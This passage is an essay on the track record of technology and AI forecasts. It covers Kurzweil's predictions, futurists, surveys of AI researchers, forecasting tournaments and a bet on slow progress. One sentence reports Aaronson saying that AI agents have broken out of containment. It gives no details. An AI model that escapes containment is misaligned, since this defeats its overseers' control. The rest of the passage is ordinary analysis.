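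Luu objects that Armstrong's percentages are shares of all the grades volunteers gave, not shares of predictions. When he averaged the grades for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false". But a prediction needs nearly unanimous support to round to "true" under this method. If eight volunteers out of ten grade it 1 (true) and two grade it 5 (false), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Rounding to "false" requires the same level of agreement, though, and ten times as many predictions reached it.

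His objection is stronger for 2009, because the volunteers gave only about three grades per prediction and chose which predictions to grade. Even so, Armstrong got almost the same result when he gave each volunteer equal weight.

### One prediction under each rule

In his forecast for 2009, Kurzweil wrote that "Cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use short-range wireless links. In 2009 wireless mice, headsets and printers were spreading, but nearly every desktop monitor still had a cable. Graders who agree on these facts can still give the prediction anything from full marks to zero.

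| Rule | Grade | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: "are disappearing" requires only a trend | Correct | 1 |
| Armstrong's own grade, with partial credit | Weakly true | 1 |
| Armstrong's own grade, counting only "true" | Weakly true | 0 |
| Luu: true as written | No | 0 |
| Split into the trend and five kinds of device | Perhaps three of six | 0.5 |

Luu graded Wikipedia's paraphrase, which leaves out the list of devices. He judged whether cables had disappeared, and remarked that they had not come close to it even by 2022. Kurzweil judged only whether cables were in the process of disappearing. His reading fits the prediction's grammar better, but it makes the prediction much less impressive.

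Compound claims are harder to score. If a claim has five independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who makes many such claims and gets an average of four details out of five right would therefore score about 33% from a grader who requires every detail to be right.

The strict rule matters most for one of Kurzweil's best predictions about AI, that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms, which breed programs by trial and error, never became nearly as important. Luu marked the whole prediction wrong because the part about genetic algorithms was wrong. This is defensible, since Kurzweil chose to name both, but readers would still have learned a good deal about how AI would develop from the part about neural networks.

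Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can inflate its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two predictions, and one volunteer reported marking the first false and the second true. The forecast had failed, but it earned half marks because Kurzweil had also said that local roads would mostly stay the same.

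Another reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster can predict Moore's law once, or make separate predictions for laptops, supercomputers and so on. The separate predictions mostly succeed or fail together, so a list of 147 predictions provides much less evidence than 147 independent ones would.

### What credit for late arrivals would change

Armstrong suggested returning to the 2019 predictions in 2029, in case Kurzweil was right but ten years early, and again in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. By December 2026 some of the misses have come true. Luu or Armstrong's volunteers marked all of these wrong:

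| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines transcribe speech so that deaf people can follow it | Early 2000s | True; ordinary phones caption live speech |
| Telephones translate between callers | Early 2000s | True; Samsung added this to its phones in 2024 |
| Computers make art and music in every field of the arts | 2019 | Largely true since image and music generators spread after 2022 |
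| Neural networks and genetic algorithms in wide use | 2019 | True only of neural networks |
| Speech and gestures replace keyboards | 2019 | False |
| Computers inside furniture, walls and jewellery everywhere | 2019 | False |
| Fully convincing virtual touch, widely available | 2019 | False |

The late successes in the table are all software, and most of the remaining failures need new hardware or new habits. In 2020, a reader commenting on Armstrong's 2009 results also thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. No single delay explains this pattern, so "right but ten years early" is a poor description of Kurzweil's record. Armstrong had expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some simply wrong.

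Counting predictions that came true late would not support the 86% figure either. If ten of Luu's misses have come true by now, the score on his list rises from 4 of 59 to 14 of 59, or 24%.

Giving any credit for late predictions is also a problem. As Armstrong observed, most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so a score that counts late ones as correct can hardly fall. With no time limit, almost anybody who predicts a possible technology will be right eventually. A fairer rule would set a limit on lateness in advance, say a quarter of the original waiting time. Predictions made in 1999 for 2019 would then have until 2024, and those for 2009 until about the middle of 2011. The prediction of call-translating phones would miss that deadline by more than a decade.

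The same allowance would have to apply to sceptics whose dates were too late. Rémi Coulom guessed that a machine would take ten years to beat a top Go professional, which was about eight years too long, and nobody calls that guess essentially correct.

Kurzweil has also moved some of his dates. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years over 15 years. In what Luu calls a habit of "rounding up", Kurzweil had started from a gain of "almost a half a year every year", when the actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

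### Luu's experts

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a wider attempt to find out which methods of prediction work. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose old predictions he could find. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, did best, with 10% of his predictions correct. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Luu could check only a few predictions by the architect Buckminster Fuller and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, and none were right. Most predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

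Everyone on the list did badly, so Luu added people with good records, whom he says he chose from memory. They were Steve Yegge, who scored about 50%; the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won 23 out of 23 bets; and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who gave few dates in their internal memos but described very well how important the web would become. Luu concluded that people who apply one or two big ideas to every subject predict badly, whether or not the ideas are correct, and that people who know a subject deeply can predict it fairly well.

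This fits what went wrong with Kurzweil's price curve, but a comparison with people chosen for their good records is not a fair test of expertise. Luu answers that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, which weakens the objection for Yegge but not for experts in general. The questions also differed in difficulty. Yegge mostly predicted moderate changes in the near future, while most of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia's list were about a transformed world twenty years ahead.

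Some of Luu's cases do not fit his conclusion well. Caplan wins mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims, which takes judgement more than knowledge of the subject. Luu notes that this method would never predict a big change early. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Bill Gates, had information as good as Gates's, yet said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning significant market share.

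Luu also looked briefly at pessimists, including Jaron Lanier and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, and thought they had done no better than optimists. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed the period to the "1970s and 1980s".

### Karnofsky's novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reached a kinder verdict. He wanted to study people who thought about the future but had not become famous for predicting it correctly. He asked the research group Arb to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, wrote that the results were not great "but weren't terrible either".

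In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky used the predictions made at least 30 years ahead and left unclear cases and near misses out of his percentages. The table also shows the percentages with those cases counted as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with unclear cases as failures | Rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
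| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's predictions, thought Clarke's were solid and Heinlein's poor, and called the overall record "fine".

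Luu would count the near misses as failures. He also found that Arb had graded some passages that were not predictions, including a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time frame of the same writer's dated predictions. This makes it impossible to say how many of the undated ones came true on time.

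The number of predictions counted can still vary when a language model extracts them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's model o1 extract the predictions from one of Asimov's articles, and it found between 12 and 17 on different runs with the same instructions. In a typical run, ten matched Arb's predictions, and seven of those got the same grade as Arb's. Where the grades differed, the model's were generally harsher.

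Luu and Karnofsky disagree more about what a hit rate of 45% means than about the novelists. Luu asks whether readers should believe such predictions as written, and they shouldn't. But the predictions may still contain useful information, which is what Karnofsky asks about. For example, if a reader would have given each claim a 5% chance and 45% came true, the predictions were informative even though most were wrong.

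| Probability given to every claim | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90%, like an overconfident futurist | 0.45 |
| 5%, like a reader who ignores futurists | 0.41 |
| 45%, like a reader who knows the futurist's record | 0.25 |

The futurist scores worst, but the reader still gains a lot by listening to the claims and discounting them. That gain depends on the assumption that the reader would otherwise have given the claims a 5% chance, which nobody measured. If the claims were obvious and the reader would have given them 45% anyway, the futurist adds nothing. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly obvious claims, such as the absence of a global economic collapse. In Armstrong's 2019 survey, the prediction with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

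One of Armstrong's readers may have had the missing baseline. He read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. He thought he had left the book at his parents' house.

Karnofsky wanted to know how past forecasts had done because he thought people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. Luu accused him of scoring them too generously, as Kurzweil had, to support that view. Luu also criticized the biological anchors model. Its probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing was assumed to become, and Luu thought that assumption had no expert basis. This was a fair criticism of the model's stated confidence, although its projection of chip prices has been fairly accurate so far.

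We can't tell from Arb's results whether expertise helps. Clarke knew a lot about rocketry and many of his predictions were about it, but his overall accuracy was almost the same as Asimov's. Experts and outsiders did not answer the same questions in either study.

### The misread column

One study seemed to compare experts with outsiders on the same question. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database that Singularity Institute researchers had compiled. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and compared the 62 they labelled expert with the 33 they labelled non-expert.

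Experts put AI 16 to 25 years in the future in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", and many people have cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

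Even with correct labels, this would have been weak evidence. A comparison of groups of 62 and 33 could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 points. The resemblance to failed predictions is also partly automatic, because a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the expert labels were wrong. The published spreadsheet had eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a date, but no column showing who was an expert. One of the eight, "expert authority", marked exactly 62 predictions, and someone had apparently read it as a list of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was the likely explanation.

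The comparison was therefore mainly between predictions based on an expert's unexplained opinion and predictions based on something else, such as a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote *Life* magazine's dubious 1970 report about Marvin Minsky.

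Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's actual background.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers gave the earliest dates, and futurists' dates were fairly close to theirs. People outside these fields were the most sceptical, and half of their predictions put AI more than 75 years away.

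After the correction, the 2012 paper no longer supports the claim that AI researchers and outsiders make the same forecasts. Its finding that experts disagreed with one another by decades still holds. The difference between the groups does not show which one is right, and many of the older predictions that AI would arrive within 25 years have already failed.

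## Which ways of reasoning and which kinds of expertise held up

The table compares sixteen forecasts made between 1998 and 2014. Few of the forecasters stated a probability, so most of the percentages are estimates based on their wording: 90% for a flat statement and 75% for "I believe". Where a forecaster said something would take a long time, the percentage is the implied chance of it happening by now. A dash marks a claim without a date or odds.

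| Date | Person (field) | Claim | Way of reasoning | Implied probability | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Moravec (robotics) | Home computers reach 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030 | Hardware curve | 90% | Reached in 2022, in 16-bit arithmetic | Hit |
| 2000 | Lanier (software) | Computers won't become brilliant engineers if software goes on as before | Programming difficulty | – | AI writes large programs, by a method he didn't foresee | Miss, with an escape clause |
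| 2001 | Kurzweil (inventor) | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ operations a second by about 2023 | Accelerating hardware curve | 90% | Far short, even in low-precision arithmetic | Miss |
| 2002 | Kapor (software) | No machine passes a long Turing test by 2029 | Machines lack bodies and experience | 90% | Machines pass short tests; nobody has held the long one | Open |
| 2004 | Silverstein (software) | 200 to 300 years until computers match a reference librarian | Programming difficulty | 5% by 2026 | Chatbots hold such conversations | Miss |
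| 2004 | Levy and Murnane (economics) | Computers cannot easily replace drivers | Tacit knowledge | – | Driverless taxis in some cities; most drivers still have jobs | Half right |
| 2004 | Yegge (software) | Data and computing power bring AI back within reach | Inside an industry | – | They did | Hit, undated |
| 2007 | Hsu (chip design) | A machine plays Go at champion level within ten years | Hardware curve and a worked design | 75% | AlphaGo, by another method | Hit |
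| 2008 | Aaronson (theory) | Human-level AI takes many centuries or millennia | Programming difficulty | 4% by 2026 | Not here | Open |
| 2009 | Legg (AI research) | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, on average 2028 | Hardware curve and neuroscience | 44% by 2026 | Not here | Open |
| 2010 | Fortner (writer) | Speech recognition is dead | A flat curve | 10% within ten years | Matched professionals in 2016 | Miss |
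| 2011 | Koch and Tononi (neuroscience) | Spotting what is wrong with any picture needs countless special modules | Machines lack integration | 10% by 2023 | General models explain odd pictures | Miss |
| 2011 | Allen and Greaves (software) | People will still be waiting for the singularity in 2100 | Complexity of the brain | 4–8% by 2026 | Not here | Open |
| 2012 | Hanson (economics, earlier AI) | Human-level AI is at least a century away | Fraction of the way travelled | 2.5–5% by 2026 | Not here, though language models are fluent | Open |
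| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents (mostly AI) | Even odds by 2040 of a machine that can do most professions | Expert judgement | 19% by 2026 | Not here | Open |
| 2014 | Coulom (AI research) | Ten years until a program beats a top Go professional | Inside the field | 12% by March 2016 | AlphaGo, March 2016 | Miss |

Five of the six misses were underestimates of what machines would do. That proportion depends on which forecasts are in the table. Including Moravec's household robots for 2010 and the driverless cars that General Motors promised for 2018 and Nissan for 2020 would add three overestimates.

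### Kinder and harsher readings

Seven of these forecasts have both a probability and an outcome. The first score in each row below uses the probability in the table. The others use the most generous and the strictest reasonable readings.

| Forecast | Brier score | Kinder reading | Harsher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, computing | 0.01 | 0.00 (99% sure) | Still open (32-bit arithmetic) |
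| Hsu | 0.06 | 0.01 (90% sure) | 0.56 (his own method has to win) |
| Coulom | 0.78 | 0.25 (even odds on a ten-year deadline) | 0.90 (5% chance of so early a win) |
| Kurzweil, computing | 0.81 | 0.56 (75% sure) | 0.98 (99% sure) |
| Fortner | 0.81 | 0.01 (must work for all speakers) | 0.96 (2% chance) |
| Koch and Tononi | 0.81 | 0.01 (must handle every possible scene) | 0.96 (2% chance) |
| Silverstein | 0.90 | 0.00 (must be as careful as a librarian) | 0.98 (90% sure of 200 years) |

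The seven forecasts average 0.60, which is worse than the 0.25 that saying 50% every time would score. The average falls to 0.12 on the kinder readings and rises to 0.89 on the harsher ones (without Moravec's). Silverstein moves from last place to nearly first if matching a librarian includes never inventing a source. Of the five misses, Kurzweil's improves least on the kinder reading, because he gave a number that anyone can check. Ranking by the kinder scores would therefore reward vagueness. Hsu stays near the top on every reading, though his lead shrinks a lot if he has to be right about the method.

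For the open forecasts, nearly everything depends on whether human-level AI has arrived.

| Forecast | Score if it has not arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 0.001–0.003 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Aaronson | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| Allen and Greaves (singularity) | 0.002–0.006 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Legg | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Legg ranks last in one column and first in the other. The column where he is last is the right one if human-level AI means doing nearly all intellectual work. The sceptics score well there, but only on the easiest part of their forecasts, the first fifteen or twenty years of a wait they expected to last a century or more.

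At least one of the sceptics no longer defends his forecast. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists of about 2006 used to name events that would make them worry, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened. He writes that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed", and that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and he was wrong. He asks whether he would have accepted this year's news as the beginning of a singularity had he seen it twenty years ago. That is a good way to avoid changing the criteria afterwards, but it doesn't show that AI can already do most people's jobs.

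### The ways of reasoning compared

Moravec's hardware curve was a good guide to the price of computing for about 25 years, but a poor guide to robots. If he was 75% sure of his household robots for 2010, he scores 0.56 on them. This record supports a more modest claim than the boldest one made for hardware curves. Yudkowsky summarised that claim in 2007, in a passage reprinted in *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, as the view that technology follows smooth curves, so "we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive", including AI.

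Armstrong and colleagues propose testing such patterns by asking whether they would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law passes, at least wherever there are free markets. They are more critical of a model by Hanson that predicts the date of the next great change from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. If Europe had had less coal, the industrial revolution might have come much later and the pattern would look different. Kurzweil's accelerating curve also does badly on this test, because it needed a new chip technology to arrive on time whenever an old one reached its limits.

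People who inferred that AI was far off because programming is difficult have the worst record on settled questions. They were right about the software they knew. But their argument left out the possibility that people would stop writing the difficult part by hand, so they gave low probabilities without seeing that these depended on one assumption. William Newman started from much the same experience of large software projects and arrived at 2028, which suggests that the experience alone did little to determine people's forecasts.

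Hanson's method of measuring the fraction of the way travelled gave him the best score so far, but it predicted the wrong century for language. Part of the problem is that progress often multiplies rather than adds. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, admits to a similar mistake about test scores in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

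Arguments that machines lack something in principle tend to rule out less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a program could still outperform people in every situation that people will ever meet. They also find that Lucas's argument tacitly assumes a real program can instantly prove everything that follows from its axioms, which no computer or person can do. Kapor, Koch and Tononi did better than Lucas in one respect, because they said what a machine would fail to do. Machines then did much of it without bodies and, if Tononi's theory is right, without consciousness.

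Citing past hype is more respectable than it sounds, but it supports a shorter wait than most people who cited it had in mind. The simplest way to turn a run of failures into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

In 2005 AI had gone about 50 years without reaching human level, so the chance of getting there by 2026 was 21/72, or 29%, with even odds by 2056. That is higher than the 19% from the researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013, and about seven times Aaronson's figure. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting year. Anyone who accepted Moravec's view that AI programs only began to get faster computers around 1990 would count 15 years of failure and get 57%. Fifty years of missed dates were therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who was sure AI would reach human level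 by 2020, but they didn't support predictions that it would take centuries.

Watching trends from inside an industry helped Yegge predict the direction of change, and helped some Google employees see by 2012 that deep learning deserved a large investment. It failed for Silverstein, who also worked at Google, and for Coulom. Insiders were good at predicting what would follow from methods they already used or watched, but they had less of an advantage when the decisive method came from elsewhere or when a much better-funded group took up their problem.

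Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions from explicit models are better than those from judgement. The cases here partly support this. Moravec and Hsu score well, and even a wrong model can be useful because other people can replace the bad number, as John Crox did with Cotra's. Nobody could do that with Silverstein's 300 years, because he never said where the figure came from.

### What each kind of expert knew

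| Expertise | What helped | What people wrongly carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Large programs improve slowly and break easily; data is valuable | Somebody has to write each ability by hand |
| Theory | No law of computing forbids AI; a hard problem can hide many others | Researchers must first see how to answer the easier questions |
| Neuroscience | Copying a particular brain is very far off | People must understand a mind before they can build one |
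| Chip design | How much computing will be available, and which physical limits are real | The search method that won at chess would win at Go |
| AI research | What current programs fail at; learning improves with computing | The recent pace of progress, or a favourite method, will continue |

The experts were usually right about the facts closest to their work. They went wrong when they assumed that AI developers would face the same obstacles they did. For instance, neuroscientists did not know how the brain stores a memory, but developers did not need to know this to build language models.

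A forecaster's job title is a poor guide to their forecast. Yegge and Silverstein both worked in software in 2004 and expected very different things. Among AI researchers, Legg's distribution gave human-level AI a 44% chance by the end of 2026, while the answers of the most-cited authors three or four years later implied about 13%. Chip designers have the best record of any group in the table, but the group has only one member. That designer was also lucky that the quantity they understood turned out to matter most.

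### Research on when experts predict well

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts over some twenty years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, specialists did hardly better than well-read people from other fields, and simple rules that extended the recent rate of change beat almost all of them. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ideas. The hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own specialty.

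Kurzweil looks like what Tetlock calls a hedgehog, a forecaster who relies on one big idea. Luu concluded from studying futurists that one or two big ideas make a poor guide to everything, which is much the same as Tetlock's finding. But Moravec also had one big idea, and he was right about computing. Tetlock's result is an average over many subjects. A single idea can work well on the subject it fits, but it works badly when a forecaster applies it to clothing, roads and life expectancy.

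James Shanteau asked in 1992 why experts in some professions have skill and others don't. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists did badly. He attributed the difference to their tasks. Experts do well when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when similar cases recur, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right.

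Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders whose instincts saved lives, reached a similar answer in 2009. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. They wrote that confidence is no substitute for these conditions. They added that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and have no skill at others, without noticing where the skill ends.

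That last point fits the forecasters in the table quite well. A chip designer finds out every year or two whether a forecast of speed was right, and a programmer learns at the end of each project how long it took. Neither gets any feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty with forecasts of catastrophe, where accuracy feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

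Feedback isn't enough without the other condition, regularity, though. Coulom had excellent feedback because his program played in tournaments, but he still expected Go to take about eight years longer than it did. Years of results had taught him how fast tree search improved, but that pace no longer applied once the method changed.

### The researcher surveys from 2016 onwards

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers correctly predicted that a machine would be able to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

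In the same article, Alexander's table for the 2022 survey marks two of the six early successes, transcribing speech in many accents and building a 3D model from a video, as not yet achieved. Without them only four came early, which makes the balance less impressive. The answers also changed with the wording. The researchers gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

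A count made in 2023 also could not include the survey's biggest errors, because they concerned milestones that researchers had put decades away.

| Asked in | Milestone for AI | Median forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2025 |
| 2016 | Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2026 |
| 2022 | Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2027 | 2025 |
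| 2022 | Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2037 | 2026 |
| December 2024 | Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | 2026 |

The last row comes from a survey of over 1,000 researchers that Todd reports. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that models became able to do mathematical research this year and can often produce a decent result within an hour. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months. The researchers surveyed in 2016 therefore predicted a date for proving theorems that was 40 years too late. Their predictions for physical tasks were too early, as they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021. Adding the early and late errors together hides both, because they cancel out.

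Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, and their forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Some of the nine had already happened when Grace asked. For example, the researchers forecast that a program would beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

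Alexander's explanation is that people who have never worked out a date give a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty. Someone who always says "six years" for a fairly hard problem will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer looks much better than the second, though the person knew no more in 2016. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had kept to a fixed date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to a fixed wait. This is a good reason not to treat the 2016 results as evidence of much skill.

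Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

### Tournaments, panels and simple extrapolation

The surveys asked experts who had little practice at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament for 169 people who were either specialists or "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record on short-range questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

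| AI result | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If one treats these as four yes-or-no questions, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.58 against 0.82. Their knowledge of AI may explain this, but the climate questions suggest that specialists may simply expect more from their own field, which makes them more accurate when the field does well. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters on those questions too, but it made them less accurate. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters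 expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend, as Tetlock had found twenty years earlier. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the median beat the rule. The rule did well partly because some quantities changed slowly and some unlikely events did not happen, so its success is weaker evidence of how well extrapolation would do when a trend breaks.

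Later panels of forecasters have again mostly expected slower progress than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, but it happened within about a year. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in April and May 2026, of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

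A group recruited mainly by a newsletter about AI did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on cybersecurity tasks and a little too high on one set of programming tasks. They also expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure of $30.4 billion, and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. People can forecast a test score well when there is a recent trend to extend, but consequences such as revenue and public worry are harder to forecast.

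These results don't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the newsletter's group, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on the risks of the coming century.

Forecasting is another field in which a specialist underestimated AI progress. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that they are now close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Trend extrapolators had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, according to Alexander's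 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

### A bet on slow progress

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasters, thought that some of their colleagues were panicking. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached before 2026. Four of the milestones were scores on tests or contests. The others were a training run of enormous size or cost, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles without a major mistake. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

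Barnett went back over the list and found an error in almost every item:

- On MMLU he had misremembered the score from random guessing, and the existing trend already pointed past 90% within a few years.
- Computing for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that, a 128-fold increase, would easily meet the condition.
- He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH problems. When he downloaded them, he judged that about 80% needed only routine calculation.
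- Programs could pass the tests in the coding benchmark without being correct.
- Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so that standard was lower than he had thought.

He still believed he had been right about the dishwashing robot. Models later passed the tests and contests, while the dishwashing and Tesla tasks remained unsolved for longer.

Betting that no more than one of the seven milestones would be reached was also riskier than it looks. If the milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance, the two men would have won only about half the time. The milestones probably tended to happen together, which would make the bet somewhat safer. The bet is weaker evidence about Barnett's beliefs than many readers assumed. He and Besiroglu made a second bet, running to 2030, in which they risked $500 to win $1,500, and Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose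 it. At those odds, a 25% chance of winning is enough to break even.

Barnett's main lesson was that he had never extended the trends. He later commented on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that past trends implied a loss "unless progress slows down by a lot". His bet, which he had meant as the cautious side, therefore depended on a slowdown he had given no reason to expect.

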